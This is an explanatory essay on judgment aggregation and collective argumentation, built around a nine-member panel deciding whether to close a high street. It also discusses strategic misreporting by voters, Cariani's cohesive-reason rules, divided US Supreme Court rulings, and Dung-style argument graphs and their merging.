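Pooling evidence can even justify a belief that no member holds. Hedden imagines an object drawn from an urn with equal numbers of black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls. One person learns only that the object is black, and another learns only that it is a cube. Each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is a black cube, but if they pool what they know, they can be certain that it is. Similarly, one member of the panel may have seen the fume measurements and another the chemist's accounts,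 and no vote on A and T would combine that evidence.

Hedden's theory relies on the controversial assumption that a given body of evidence supports only one attitude towards each claim. It is also hard to use, because a panel can't look up which of its beliefs are true. Hedden accepts this and distinguishes what a group should believe from the procedure that will bring it closest to those beliefs. To choose a procedure, he recommends studying how voting rules perform in practice. He also concedes that his approach is less plausible for preferences. It can help the panel predict what would happen to the chemist, but it is much less help in deciding how much the chemist matters.

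### Denying a reason to win the verdict

All these procedures assume that members report what they believe. Under the premise-based procedure, Members 4 to 6 have a motive to misreport. They think closure would clean the air but ruin the shops, and they know that voting on each condition separately will close the street. If two of them deny A, its support falls from 6 to 4, short of a majority, and the street stays open. Members 7 to 9 can do the same by denying T.

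If both groups do this, each condition fails by 6 votes to 3. The verdict is the one most members wanted, but the published reasons misreport what they think. The panel's record, and any composite a clerk wrote from the votes, would state that closure would neither clean the air nor spare the shops, although two thirds of the members think it would clean the air and two thirds think it would spare the shops.

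List shows that this pattern is general. If members care only about the verdict, those who want closure should vote for every condition and everyone else should vote against every condition. The premise-based procedure then always produces the same verdict as the conclusion-based one. If members care more about getting the group's reasons right, they have no motive to misreport their views on the conditions, and the two procedures can still produce different verdicts.

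Franz Dietrich and List proved a theorem about which rules prevent this when members may submit any consistent set of answers. A rule never lets a member bring the group's answer to a question into line with her own by misreporting if and only if it has two properties. The first, called independence, is that the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question. The second is that extra support for an answer never causes the group to abandon it. Independence stops Member 4 from changing the verdict by lying about the air. The second property ensures that lying about the verdict itself can only push it away from what she wants.

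The premise-based procedure gives up the independence part of systematicity, since its verdict depends on votes about other questions. Distance-based rules also give up independence. List reports a further result of his and Dietrich's that, for problems like the street panel's, no rule can resist misreporting while also accepting every consistent combination of answers, treating members alike, following unanimous opinions and always producing a complete and consistent position.

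A group can remove the incentive to lie by requiring less of its rule. It can vote on the verdict alone, or leave questions open unless a large majority agrees. Nehring and Puppe build independence and the other property into their rules, so members of a panel that adopted the looser standard about air and trade would also have no reason to lie.

Discussion may also discourage misreporting. List mentions that people who argue in public risk their reputations if others catch them lying, and that they may come to think more about the group. He says it is speculation that this makes people care about reasons for their own sake. Written answers give the clerk a modest check on misreporting, at least if the members wrote them before they knew how the vote would work. After writing three sentences about the school crossing, Member 4 would find it awkward to deny that the air would improve, although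 she could say she had meant the traffic.

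## Agreement on a verdict for different reasons

Six of the nine members of the street panel want to leave the street open to cars. Members 4 to 6 think closure would ruin the shops, and Members 7 to 9 think it would do little to improve the air. Each group also thinks the other's claim is false. Any reason the panel gives for keeping the street open will therefore have the support of at most three members, so it isn't obvious that the panel has a position, even though a majority agrees on the verdict.

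Whether it matters that a group's members agree for different reasons depends on who needs their verdict. Cariani (2011), in *Aggregation, Reasons and Dynamics*, notes that people sometimes want a group's judgment regardless of the reasons behind it, and sometimes want one based on cohesive reasons.

### Two agreements with the same votes

In *Aggregating with Reason(s)* (2013), the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani develops this distinction into a theory. He separates finding a consistent group position from stating the group's reasons for it, and uses two cases to show that a rule can do the first without being able to do the second.

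In one case, you have invested equally in two companies, Cookbooks and Shoes. One of your stockbrokers, Bob, thinks Cookbooks will rise by 10 per cent next week and Shoes will stay level. The other, Jim, thinks Shoes will rise by 10 per cent and Cookbooks will stay level. Both forecasts imply that your portfolio will gain 5 per cent. In the other case, Jodie and Karl see someone far off in a park. Both judge that the person is a child, and Jodie bases this on the person's size and speed. Jodie also thinks she can tell that the child is a boy, while Karl thinks he can tell that the child is a girl.

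| | First claim (Cookbooks rises / a boy) | Second claim (Shoes rises / a girl) | Shared claim (5 per cent gain / a child) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, or Jodie | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jim, or Karl | No | Yes | Yes |

Jodie and Karl can safely agree that they are looking at a child, because their quarrel about boys and girls came after that judgment and doesn't affect it. The brokers' agreement looks more like a coincidence. If each is right only about the company he expects to rise, the portfolio gains 10 per cent, and if each is right only about the company he expects to stay level, it gains nothing. Cariani thinks there is some pressure to say that the brokers should not announce a 5 per cent gain, though he admits that intuitions differ. (Averaging their forecasts for each company would give 5 per cent as well.)

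An aggregation rule that takes only the members' opinions as inputs has the same input table in both cases, so it must accept the shared claim in both or in neither.

In the premise-based procedure, the group decides before voting which claims are reasons and which one is the verdict. Cariani objects that members often disagree about this. He imagines a university that is considering a basketball programme, a volleyball programme and a new gym, which it would need if it started both programmes. One administrator wants both programmes and takes that as a reason to buy the gym. Another wants basketball but won't pay for a gym, and takes that as a reason against volleyball. The first administrator therefore treats the claim about the gym as a conclusion, while the second treats it as a premise. Even two people with identical opinions can derive them in opposite orders, which may not change what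 the group should accept but does change how it should explain its position.

### Recording what rests on what

In ordinary judgment aggregation, each member submits a complete and consistent set of opinions on the questions. Cariani's remedy is to have each member also list which of these opinions they base on which others. Member 4's list includes "the street should stay open, because the shops would fail", and Member 1's includes "the street should close, because the air would become markedly cleaner and the shops would survive".

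An entry requires only that the member accept both the claim and everything she bases it on. The reason does not have to prove the claim, so a member could base "the shops would survive" on what happened in a neighbouring town. A statement can also prove a claim without being anyone's reason for it. "The air would improve and the shops would survive" proves "the air would improve", but hardly anyone believes the air would improve because of the combined statement. The list also distinguishes two independent reasons from one reason with two parts. A member who thinks that closure would fail on both air and trade, and that either failure is enough to reject it, gets two entries and counts as a supporter of each.

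Members give a claim strong cohesive support if they all accept the same reason, which may have several parts, and each of them bases the claim on it. Cariani also treats members as cohesive with one another if they accept a claim directly, with no recorded reason. The panel recorded no reasons for A (markedly cleaner air), so members 1 to 6 support it cohesively. The six opponents of closure do not support their verdict cohesively, because they fall into two groups of three with different reasons.

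### Four rules on the street panel

Each of Cariani's rules takes the largest set of members who support a claim cohesively and checks whether that set is large enough. Under cohesive majority, the set must contain more than half of the whole group. Under discounting majority, it only has to outnumber the members who reject the claim, so members who accept the claim for some other reason count neither for nor against it.

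Cohesive supermajority and discounting supermajority use the same two comparisons with a higher threshold. The threshold is (x − 1)/x, where x is the size of the largest set of claims that can't all be true together, though any smaller selection of them can. On the street panel, given the agreed standard, that set is "cleaner air", "surviving shops" and "leave the street open". Any two of these are compatible, but all three are not, so x is 3 and support must exceed two thirds.

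| Rule | Cleaner air, and likewise surviving shops (6 for, 3 against) | Leave open (largest set 3, 3 against) | Close (largest set 3, 6 against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive majority | 6/9 exceeds 1/2: accept | 3/9: no position | 3/9: no position |
| Discounting majority | 6 exceeds 3: accept | 3 does not exceed 3: no position | 3 does not exceed 6: no position |
| Cohesive supermajority | 6/9 does not exceed 2/3: no position | 3/9: no position | 3/9: no position |
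| Discounting supermajority | 6/9 does not exceed 2/3: no position | 3/6: no position | 3/9: no position |

Under both majority rules, the panel accepts two reasons but reaches no verdict. But Cariani says that a group can add the logical consequences of what it has accepted. Once the clerk adds them, the verdict is to close the street, as it was under the premise-based procedure.

Cariani states a theorem that cohesive majority and the premise-based procedure always agree when each member bases her verdict on the conditions as logic requires. On the street panel, this holds in one direction. If more than half the members base a verdict on the same conditions, each of those conditions also has a majority, so the premise-based procedure reaches the same verdict. The converse fails until the clerk adds the consequences, because only three members accept both conditions, so closure has only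 three cohesive supporters.

Cariani also defines the group's reason for a claim it accepts. It is the reason shared by the largest cohesive set of supporters, as long as no other set ties with it and the group accepts that reason too. By this definition, the panel's reason for closing the street is that the air would improve and the shops would survive. The panel can give the resident this reason, although only Members 1 to 3 believe it.

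The two majority rules can reach different verdicts when one member changes position. Suppose Member 3 decides that the shops would fail and opposes closure. A then has 6 supporters against 3, T (surviving shops) has 5 against 4, and Members 3 to 6 share a reason for leaving the street open. Under discounting majority, those four outnumber the two remaining supporters of closure, so the panel accepts both conditions but also decides to leave the street open, which contradicts its standard. Under cohesive majority, four of the nine members are too few, so the panel accepts only the two conditions. It then adds what follows from them and closes the street against the wishes of seven members.

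The supermajority rules can't produce such contradictions, for the same reason that a requirement of seven votes out of nine can't. They leave the panel silent, but discounting supermajority does better when the standard also requires a new bus route. In that version of the case, a different three members doubt each condition, and all nine want the street left open. Four claims now conflict, so the threshold rises to three quarters, and none of the conditions reaches it with six supporters out of nine. Leaving the street open has only three cohesive supporters for any one reason, but nobody rejects it, so its score is 3 out of 3 and the panel accepts it. The panel can't state a reason, because three sets of members tie for the largest. Accepting the verdict without a reason seems to reflect such a panel's views fairly. Cohesive supermajority would leave the panel silent here as well, and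 cohesive majority, with consequences added, would close a street that everyone wants open.

The choice between the two comparisons also determines whether the stockbrokers take a position on the 5 per cent gain. Under either cohesive rule, the pair in the park accepts that the figure is a child, but the brokers take no position on the gain, because only one of the two supports it for any given reason. Under either discounting rule, both claims are accepted, since nobody opposes them. None of the four rules both accepts every unanimous opinion and treats the brokers differently from the pair in the park.

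### When reasons differ but don't conflict

Requiring members to give identical reasons is demanding. If one member writes that the butcher would close and another writes that the chemist would, their reasons differ, even though both fear for the shops. A clerk who files both reasons under "trade" would count the members as cohesive, but one using finer categories would not. How the clerk sorts sentences already affected a simple count of mentions, and here it can decide whether the group has a position at all.

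Cariani agrees that his definition is too strict. He suggests a looser test, under which members are cohesive if their reasons don't undermine each other. He doubts that logic alone can show when two reasons undermine each other, and leaves this to be judged in each application. The street panel shows why this can be hard to judge. A clerk might count all six opponents as cohesive, because "the shops would fail" and "the air would not improve" could both be true. But Members 4 to 6 expect cleaner air, and Members 7 to 9 expect the shops to survive, so each group rejects the other's reason. If the clerk counts them together anyway, then under cohesive majority the panel accepts both conditions but still decides to leave the street open, which is the original contradiction.

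The looser test also makes it harder to say what the group's reason is. Cariani imagines scientists who reach one conclusion from separate datasets. They might share a reason if someone could write a neutral description of the evidence that each scientist would accept and regard as supporting the conclusion. He considers discussion a natural way to find this description, because a formula can't supply it. If no such description exists, the group has no collective reason.

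Members who give no reasons have an advantage under these rules. If the six opponents of closure wrote only "leave it open", Cariani's definitions would treat them as cohesive, and their verdict would pass under cohesive majority by six to three. It fails because they explain themselves. A member who understood the rule would therefore have a motive to withhold her reasons. Cariani does show that the group's answer to a question, before the clerk adds consequences, depends only on the members' answers to that question and their reasons for those answers. He leaves for later work how far this protects a group from misreporting. A town that used such a rule would at least have to require a reason from everyone.

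If Cariani's rules give no verdict, the cars stay on the street, as they would under a seven-vote requirement. Six members wanted that outcome and three did not. Cariani presents his rules as conditions under which a group that has deliberated can claim a verdict backed by reasons, and he doesn't recommend them for voting. The group could therefore treat the lack of a verdict as a signal to keep talking.

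He also looked for ways to make the rules less conservative. One idea is to use the lowest threshold that keeps the group consistent given the opinions its members actually hold. For the street panel, a threshold of one half already achieves this under cohesive majority, and with consequences added the street would close. In *Local Supermajorities*, Cariani (2015) studied two rules for ordinary judgments whose thresholds depend partly on the members' opinions. Both relate to the principle that if a majority accepts a whole set of judgments, the group should accept it too. That principle wouldn't settle the matter for the street panel, because no complete set of judgments has more than three supporters.

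### Agreeing without a full theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks groups are often right to stop before they have agreed on everything. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this makes society more stable and lets people with different outlooks show each other respect. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1996) suggests that such agreements also play a large part in democratic discussion.

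People can also agree on an abstract principle but disagree about how it applies. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on particular practices from agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which lets people write a constitution together while they disagree about what it requires. Cariani quotes Sunstein's example of people who all know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Similarly, a town might agree that the high street should be "for everyone" but still disagree about whether to allow cars.

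The six opponents of closure don't agree in the way Sunstein describes in courts, because they don't share even a narrow explanation. They would share one if all six thought the shops would fail, even if some cared about the butcher's livelihood and others wanted a chemist within walking distance. Cariani's rules would then count the six as cohesive, because the panel records only the immediate reasons for the verdict. Cariani worries that this is too lenient, since two people may share a reason but have very different grounds for it. Sunstein thinks that leaving those deeper grounds alone helps make the agreement possible.

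How far a group's members should agree on their reasons depends on what the group will use the agreement for. If the town is deciding about only one street, it doesn't matter that one member is thinking of the butcher and another of the chemist. But if the panel's report will guide decisions on other streets, these members will disagree when a street has a butcher and no chemist.

### What a later court can follow

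Courts often face this problem because their decisions bind other courts. Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states. Quimbee's case summary *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co* reports that the Supreme Court had held in 1805 that a citizen of Washington, D.C. was not a citizen of a state. In 1940 Congress still passed an Act that let federal courts hear disputes between citizens of D.C. and citizens of the states. When a D.C. company sued a Virginia company in Maryland, the trial court held the Act unconstitutional and the court of appeals agreed. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the Act in *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co., Inc* (1949).

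Five of the nine justices voted to uphold the Act, on two different grounds. Robert Jackson, joined by two others, argued that Congress could pass it under its power to govern the capital, even though the capital was not a state. Wiley Rutledge, joined by one other, rejected that argument and held that the capital should count as a state for this purpose. The four dissenters rejected both arguments.

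| Justices | Power over the capital is enough? | The capital counts as a state? | Act valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and two others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rutledge and one other | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four dissenters | No | No | No |
| Votes in favour | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The Court counted votes on the verdict, so the Act survived and the company could sue. Six justices rejected one ground for upholding the Act and seven rejected the other, so a vote on each ground would have struck it down, as would cohesive majority with consequences added. A judge who later had to decide what else Congress could do for residents of the capital would find that a majority of the Court had rejected every available explanation for the verdict.

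The U.S. Supreme Court later gave lower courts a rule for such decisions in *Marks v. United States* (1977). The defendants had been convicted of transporting obscene material, and had wanted the jury to apply a lenient definition of obscenity from an earlier case, *Memoirs v. Massachusetts*. The court of appeals noted that no more than three justices had ever supported this definition at once, and apparently concluded that it had never been law. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that if no single rationale has the support of five justices, lower courts may follow the justices who "concurred in the judgments on the narrowest grounds". In *Memoirs*, three justices had relied on the lenient definition and two more had voted the same way on broader grounds, so the definition was law and the defendants won.

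The rule works when the broader ground implies the narrower one. *Left at the Altar* gives the example of *Furman v. Georgia*, a 1972 death penalty case in which two justices thought the penalty was always unconstitutional and three thought it was unconstitutional as Georgia then applied it. The first view implies the second, so the second has five supporters in substance, although only three justices adopted it.

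In *Tidewater*, neither ground contains the other. A justice who thinks the capital is a state need not think that Congress could have passed the Act if it weren't. Similarly, a member of the street panel can have doubts about the air without having doubts about the shops.

Lower courts disagree about what to follow when a majority of Supreme Court justices agrees on a result but not on the reasons for it. The Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can't Agree?* (2018) describes two approaches. Some courts follow an opinion only if its reasoning is part of the reasoning of a majority, and otherwise treat only the specific result as binding. Others follow whichever opinion gives the narrowest basis for the result, even if most of the justices rejected that basis.

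The second approach can give one person great power. In *Freeman v. United States*, the question was whether prisoners who had agreed to a particular sentence in a plea deal could have it reduced after the official sentencing guidelines became more lenient. Four justices said they generally could. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would allow a reduction only if the deal expressly used the guidelines to set the sentence. The remaining four dissented. The other eight justices thought Sotomayor's test would produce arbitrary and unworkable results, but most federal courts of appeals treated it as the law because it was the narrowest.

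In *Hughes v. United States*, the Supreme Court had a chance to clarify the rule. At the hearing, Justice Samuel Alito described a group choosing a film. Four want a romantic comedy, two want a romantic comedy in French, and four want a mystery. He doubted that the two who want French are a subset of those who want a romantic comedy. Choosing the narrowest preference would send all ten to a French film, which eight had not asked for. In June 2018 the Court decided the case on other grounds and left the rule's meaning open.

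If later courts require shared reasoning, many divided decisions give them almost no guidance, but if they don't, they may have to follow reasoning that most of the justices rejected. Requiring shared reasoning seems better for a town, because its next panel can look at the evidence again. The US government argued against that requirement in *Hughes* because it wanted the law to be uniform across the country, but a town has little need for uniformity between two of its streets.

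### Two recent rulings

Judges who disagree about some of the reasons for a verdict can still share others. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not allow the president to impose tariffs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the Court as split into three camps. Three of the six justices relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to hand over highly consequential powers. The other three, including Justice Elena Kagan, thought the doctrine unnecessary. But all six joined the part of the opinion that interprets the law's wording and concludes that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

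Cohesive majority would therefore accept the verdict and give the wording as the Court's reason. This assumes the wording alone was enough for the three justices who also used the doctrine. Their signatures suggest it was, but a clerk who had only a list of each justice's reasons would need to ask them.

Readers can also count how many justices agree about the doctrine itself, regardless of how each voted on the tariffs. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation compares the opinions of Chief Justice John Roberts and Kagan with the dissent, and concludes that a majority of justices think an action's significance is not enough to trigger the doctrine. The commentator assembled this majority on a premise after the fact, from opinions that disagree about whether the premise mattered.

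The U.S. Supreme Court divided more awkwardly in August 2025, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, had issued guidance on what it would no longer support and had cancelled many grants. A trial judge struck down both the guidance and the cancellations, and the government asked the Court to suspend his rulings during its appeal. The justices voted as follows.

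| Justices | Suspend the ruling on cancelled grants? | Suspend the ruling on the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | No | No |
| Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh | Yes | Yes |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| The Court | Yes, by 5 to 4 | No, by 5 to 4 |

Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the dispute over the grants probably belonged in a special court for claims against the government, but that the trial judge could hear the challenge to the guidance. Roberts replied that if the judge could strike down the guidance, he could also strike down the cancellations that resulted from it. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought the whole case was about grant money and belonged in the special court.

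The justices can be placed on a line with Barrett in the middle, so the Court's order matches her answers and is consistent. Each half of the order had five votes, but only Barrett held the combined position. Each of the other eight justices would have given the same answer on both halves.

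## Combining arguments that attack one another

So far, each reason has counted directly for or against closing the street, but people also answer each other's reasons. Member 4 says the shops would lose customers who come by car. Member 1 replies that a car park behind the shops would bring those customers back, and Member 5 points out that the council has no money for one. Member 5's remark is hard to classify as a reason for or against closure, because it matters to closure only as an answer to Member 1.

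### Which arguments stand

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a model of such exchanges called abstract argumentation. It represents each argument as a point and each attack as an arrow from one argument to another, and ignores what the arguments consist of. The discussion above has four arguments.

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The town should close the street, because the air would be cleaner | Nothing |
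| Shops | The shops would lose customers who come by car | Closure |
| Car park | A car park behind the shops would bring them back | Shops |
| Money | The council can't pay for a car park | Car park |

*Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) describes a procedure for deciding which arguments to accept. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. The procedure starts with an empty set, replaces it with all the arguments it defends, and repeats this until the set stops changing.

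1. The empty set defends only Money, which has no attackers.
2. The set {Money} defends Money and Shops, because Money attacks Car park, the only attacker of Shops.
3. The set {Money, Shops} defends the same two arguments. It doesn't defend Closure, because only Car park attacks Shops.

Theorists call the final set the grounded extension. Here it contains Money and Shops, so the argument for closure is rejected. If Member 2 then finds a grant that would pay for the car park, the clerk adds a fifth argument, Grant, which attacks Money. The grounded extension becomes Grant, Car park and Closure.

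The model has no weights, so one unanswered objection defeats an argument, however weak the objection is and however much else supports the argument.

Some graphs allow more than one reasonable position. Suppose Member 1 replies that parking charges would pay for the car park, so that Car park and Money attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. To describe the positions people might still take, theorists label each argument accepted, rejected or undecided. A member accepts an argument if and only if she rejects all its attackers, and rejects it if and only if she accepts at least one of them. Otherwise she is undecided. One member could therefore accept Car park and Closure and reject the other two, a second could do the reverse, and a third could be undecided about all four.

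### One graph, several positions

Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, distinguish two tasks for a group. One arises when members share a graph but accept different arguments, and the other when they draw different graphs.

In *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014) give an example of three detectives who share a graph of arguments. A witness saw someone dressed like the suspect at the scene of a murder, but there is credible evidence that the suspect was at a party. These two arguments attack each other, and the witness's report also attacks the presumption that the suspect is innocent. One detective believes the evidence about the party and two believe the witness. An obvious rule, argument-wise plurality, gives each argument the label with the most votes. Under this rule, the group adopts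 the consistent position held by the two detectives who believe the witness.

The rule can also go wrong. Suppose all nine members of the street panel now support closure, but closure would push traffic into Mill Lane and jam it. The council can afford only one of three remedies: a one-way system, a ban on lorries or new traffic lights. The argument for each remedy attacks the objection about jams and the arguments for the other two remedies. Three members back each remedy.

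| Argument | Accept | Reject | Label under plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 9 | 0 | Accepted |
| Jams in Mill Lane | 0 | 9 | Rejected |
| Each of the three remedies | 3 | 6 | Rejected |

The panel has rejected the objection and every answer to it. This breaks the rule that a rejected argument must have an accepted attacker, although each member's own labels follow it. The conflict resembles the one behind List and Pettit's theorem. Awad and colleagues prove several impossibility results about consistency and ties, and identify restrictions on the graph under which plurality gives consistent results.

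Caminada and Pigozzi proposed rules that never contradict any member. In the strictest one, the sceptical operator, the group first accepts only what every member accepts and rejects only what every member rejects, and is undecided about the rest. It then withdraws any acceptance or rejection that is no longer supported. In the Mill Lane case, the group starts by rejecting the objection and accepting closure, as all nine members do, and is undecided about the remedies. But it can't reject the objection without accepting a remedy, and it can't accept closure without rejecting the objection, so it ends up undecided about both.

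### Merging different graphs

Members who draw different graphs could vote on each arrow. Take the three residents whose rankings of closing the street, closing it at weekends and leaving it open formed a cycle. Only one plan can go ahead, so the arguments for the three plans conflict. Each resident draws an arrow from one argument to another if she finds the first more convincing.

| Attack | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Majority |
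|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing attacks weekends | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weekends attacks open | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open attacks closing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three reverse attacks have one supporter each. No resident drew a cycle, and each could say which plan's argument stood, but the merged graph is a cycle in which no argument stands. Any two of the arguments conflict, and no single one can defend itself, because each attacks a different argument from the one attacking it.

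If the residents disagree about the arrows because they rank air, trade and convenience differently, they can first combine their rankings and then derive the attacks from the combined ranking, as *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) explains. A single strict ranking can't produce a cycle of attacks, but Arrow's theorem applies again when the rankings are combined.

Merging can also overturn a unanimous verdict even when there is no cycle. Suppose Members 1 to 3 all support closure. Member 1 thinks the car park answers the objection about the shops. Member 2 answers it by saying that people on foot would spend more. Member 3 thinks so few customers come by car that losing them is no objection.

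| | Shops attacks Closure | Car park attacks Shops | People on foot attacks Shops | Does Closure stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | No | No |

Chen and Endriss use a case of this form in a proof. They study which shared features of the members' graphs are preserved when the graphs are merged. The table below covers rules that decide each attack separately, treat all attacks alike, include any attack that everyone drew, and never add one that nobody drew.

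| Feature of every member's graph | Rules that always preserve it |
|---|---|
| The arguments in a given set don't attack each other | All of them |
| In addition, the set defends all its members (four or more arguments) | Among rules that treat members alike and never drop an attack because it gains support, only the nomination rule |
| There are no cycles, or the grounded extension isn't empty (at least as many arguments as members) | Only rules that let at least one member veto any attack |
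| A given argument stands (four or more arguments) | Only copying one member's graph |
| The grounded extension is a given set (five or more arguments) | Only copying one member's graph |

The nomination rule includes every attack that at least one member draws. For Members 1 to 3, it would include both answers to the objection, so closure would stand. But the rule can also reject an argument that every member accepts. Suppose Member 1 draws the arrows from Car park to Shops and from Shops to Closure, while Member 2 draws only the arrow from Money to Car park. Closure stands in both their graphs. Together, their arrows form the original chain of four arguments, in which closure falls.

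The result about cycles is less restrictive when there are few arguments. With four arguments, the nine-member panel can avoid creating a cycle by requiring seven votes for each attack, the same threshold that kept its judgments free of contradictions. With nine arguments, it would have to require all nine votes, and nine people writing freely will probably produce more than nine arguments.

A group can avoid these results by dropping the requirement to decide each attack separately. One method chooses the graph with the smallest total distance from the members' graphs, much as distance-based rules do for judgments. Chen and Endriss note that these rules can guarantee particular properties but are computationally intractable. *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks*, by Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic, concludes that no existing method is fully satisfactory and that some proposed requirements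 are too demanding. The case of Members 1 to 3 partly supports the second point. They all want closure, but if a resident asks how the shops will survive, they have no answer that a majority accepts.

The three members could instead each work out which arguments stand and then vote on those, which would approve closure by 3 votes to 0. Bodanza, Tohmé and Auday (2017), in *Collective argumentation*, report that some theorists call this approach naive because it discards the attacks that led each member to her position. Others defend it for combining the conclusions of several expert groups, where the structure of each group's debate matters less. This disagreement is a version of the choice between voting on reasons and voting on the verdict.

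### Opinions about the links

In Dung's model, a link between two arguments can only be an attack. Ganzer, Criado and colleagues (2023), in *A Model to Support Collective Reasoning*, developed a more flexible model for online debates. Participants propose statements and relationships, where a relationship is reasoning that leads from one or more statements to another. Each participant then rates every statement from −1 (very undesirable) to 1 (very desirable), and every relationship from 0 (no agreement with the reasoning) to 1 (full agreement).

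Their example is a proposal to build a sports centre, which might diminish the historical character of the neighbourhood.

| | Sports centre | Loss of historical character | Would the centre cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Participant 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Participant 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mean | −0.03 | −0.33 | 0.6 |

A participant's rating of the sports centre is her direct opinion of it. Her ratings of its consequences, and of the reasoning that leads to them, make up her indirect opinion. Her views are coherent if the two roughly match. Ganzer and colleagues don't require coherence, since people may want the centre and still regret its effect on the neighbourhood. A group can use either kind of opinion. The mean direct opinion of the centre is almost neutral, while the participants' view of its one listed consequence is clearly negative.

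Ganzer and colleagues define two families of functions for combining the ratings. Some functions ignore the links between statements, and others use them to different degrees. They assess the functions against properties adapted from social choice theory, in four scenarios that differ in how much the participants agree and how coherent their opinions are. They show that the group's opinion can be coherent even when the participants disagree and hold incoherent opinions.

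An invented example shows why no function is likely to have every attractive property. Ana and Ben both rate closing the street at 1. Ana is sure it would bring cafés, which she rates at 1, and sure it would not bring more cyclists, whom she rates at −1. Ben is sure it would bring more cyclists, whom he rates at 1, and sure it would not bring cafés, which he rates at −1. Both opinions are coherent. If the clerk averages their ratings of each statement separately, closure gets 1 and both consequences get 0. This treats Ana and Ben alike and respects their agreement, but the group strongly supports a plan while being indifferent to its consequences. If the clerk instead calculates the value of closure from the group's ratings of the consequences, closure gets 0. This makes the group's opinion coherent but overrides the rating that both members gave closure.

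Coherence in a group is also sometimes uninformative, because averaging can produce it from incoherent ratings. Suppose Carl rates closure at 1 and its only consequence at −1, Dora does the reverse, and both are sure the consequence would follow. Neither person's ratings are coherent, but their average ratings are, since both statements average 0.

Averaging these ratings also requires participants' units to be comparable. The model doesn't allow cycles, a limitation Ganzer and colleagues accept. But it is fast enough that they calculated collective opinions in real time, on modest hardware, for debates larger than any online debate they knew of.

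### What people find acceptable

The formal results leave a group to choose between following the majority on each argument and refusing to contradict any member. Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-Enabled Collective Intelligence*, asked people which outcome they preferred. They recruited 400 US residents online in 2015 and paid each 25 cents to read six short stories about a committee. In one story the committee considered whether the government should stock up on flu medicine, and in another whether to ban a footballer for three games.

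Participants saw the arguments and the committee's votes on them, then decided whether the committee should accept the conclusion, as most of its members did, or declare itself undecided and leave the decision to another body. Half the stories, such as the one about the ban, involved harm to an individual. Awad and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to see votes of either nine to one or six to four, and to one of four framings. The first framing added nothing, and the second repeated the consequences of the decision. In the third, participants read that every committee member would have to defend the decision, and in the fourth, that every member would share responsibility if it proved wrong.

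| Stories | Participants' choices that followed the majority |
|---|---|
| All | 64% |
| Votes of six to four | 58% |
| Harm to an individual | 59% |
| No harm to an individual | 68% |

The paper also gives 64 per cent for votes of nine to one. This is probably a misprint, because two groups of roughly equal size can't average 64 per cent if one is at 64 and the other at 58. The paper's analysis of variance implies a gap of about 12 percentage points, which would put the figure near 70.

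Participants chose the majority's conclusion significantly more often than chance in 11 of the 16 combinations of conditions, including all eight in which the vote was nine to one. They never significantly preferred indecision. When the vote was close and the decision would harm someone, they were divided.

The framing made no significant difference. This matters because Caminada and Pigozzi say a major advantage of their rules is that every member can defend the outcome in public. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may weigh the discomfort of members who must defend a decision they opposed against the discomfort of everyone defending indecision. With a vote of six to four, following the majority causes less total discomfort if defending indecision is more than 40% as unpleasant as defending a decision one voted against.

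These participants weren't on the committee, though, and one sentence about sharing the blame is a weak substitute for facing angry shopkeepers. Awad and colleagues also caution that they used only a few kinds of graph and tested people's views of outcomes, not of the rules themselves. In all the stories, the majority's views on the arguments supported the majority's conclusion, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases like Mill Lane, where following the majority on every argument produces a contradiction.

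### Turning speech into a graph

The main practical difficulty is turning what people said into arguments and arrows, which someone has to do before any of these rules apply. Suppose a member writes, "We could build a car park behind the shops, if there were any money." One clerk records only the proposal for a car park, which answers the objection about the shops, so closure stands. Another clerk also records the lack of money as an attack on the car park, so closure falls. The verdict changes because, in a chain of attacks, adding or removing a link at the top reverses the status of every argument below it.

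One reply is to let participants build the graph and dispute its links. Ganzer, Criado and colleagues (2020) point out, in an earlier version of their paper, that a participant may see support where someone else has drawn an attack. In their model, the graph records only that two statements are connected, and each participant judges the connection, so the clerk doesn't have to decide which links are attacks. But somebody still has to word the statements, and residents who would write a letter may not want to rate thirty statements and forty links.

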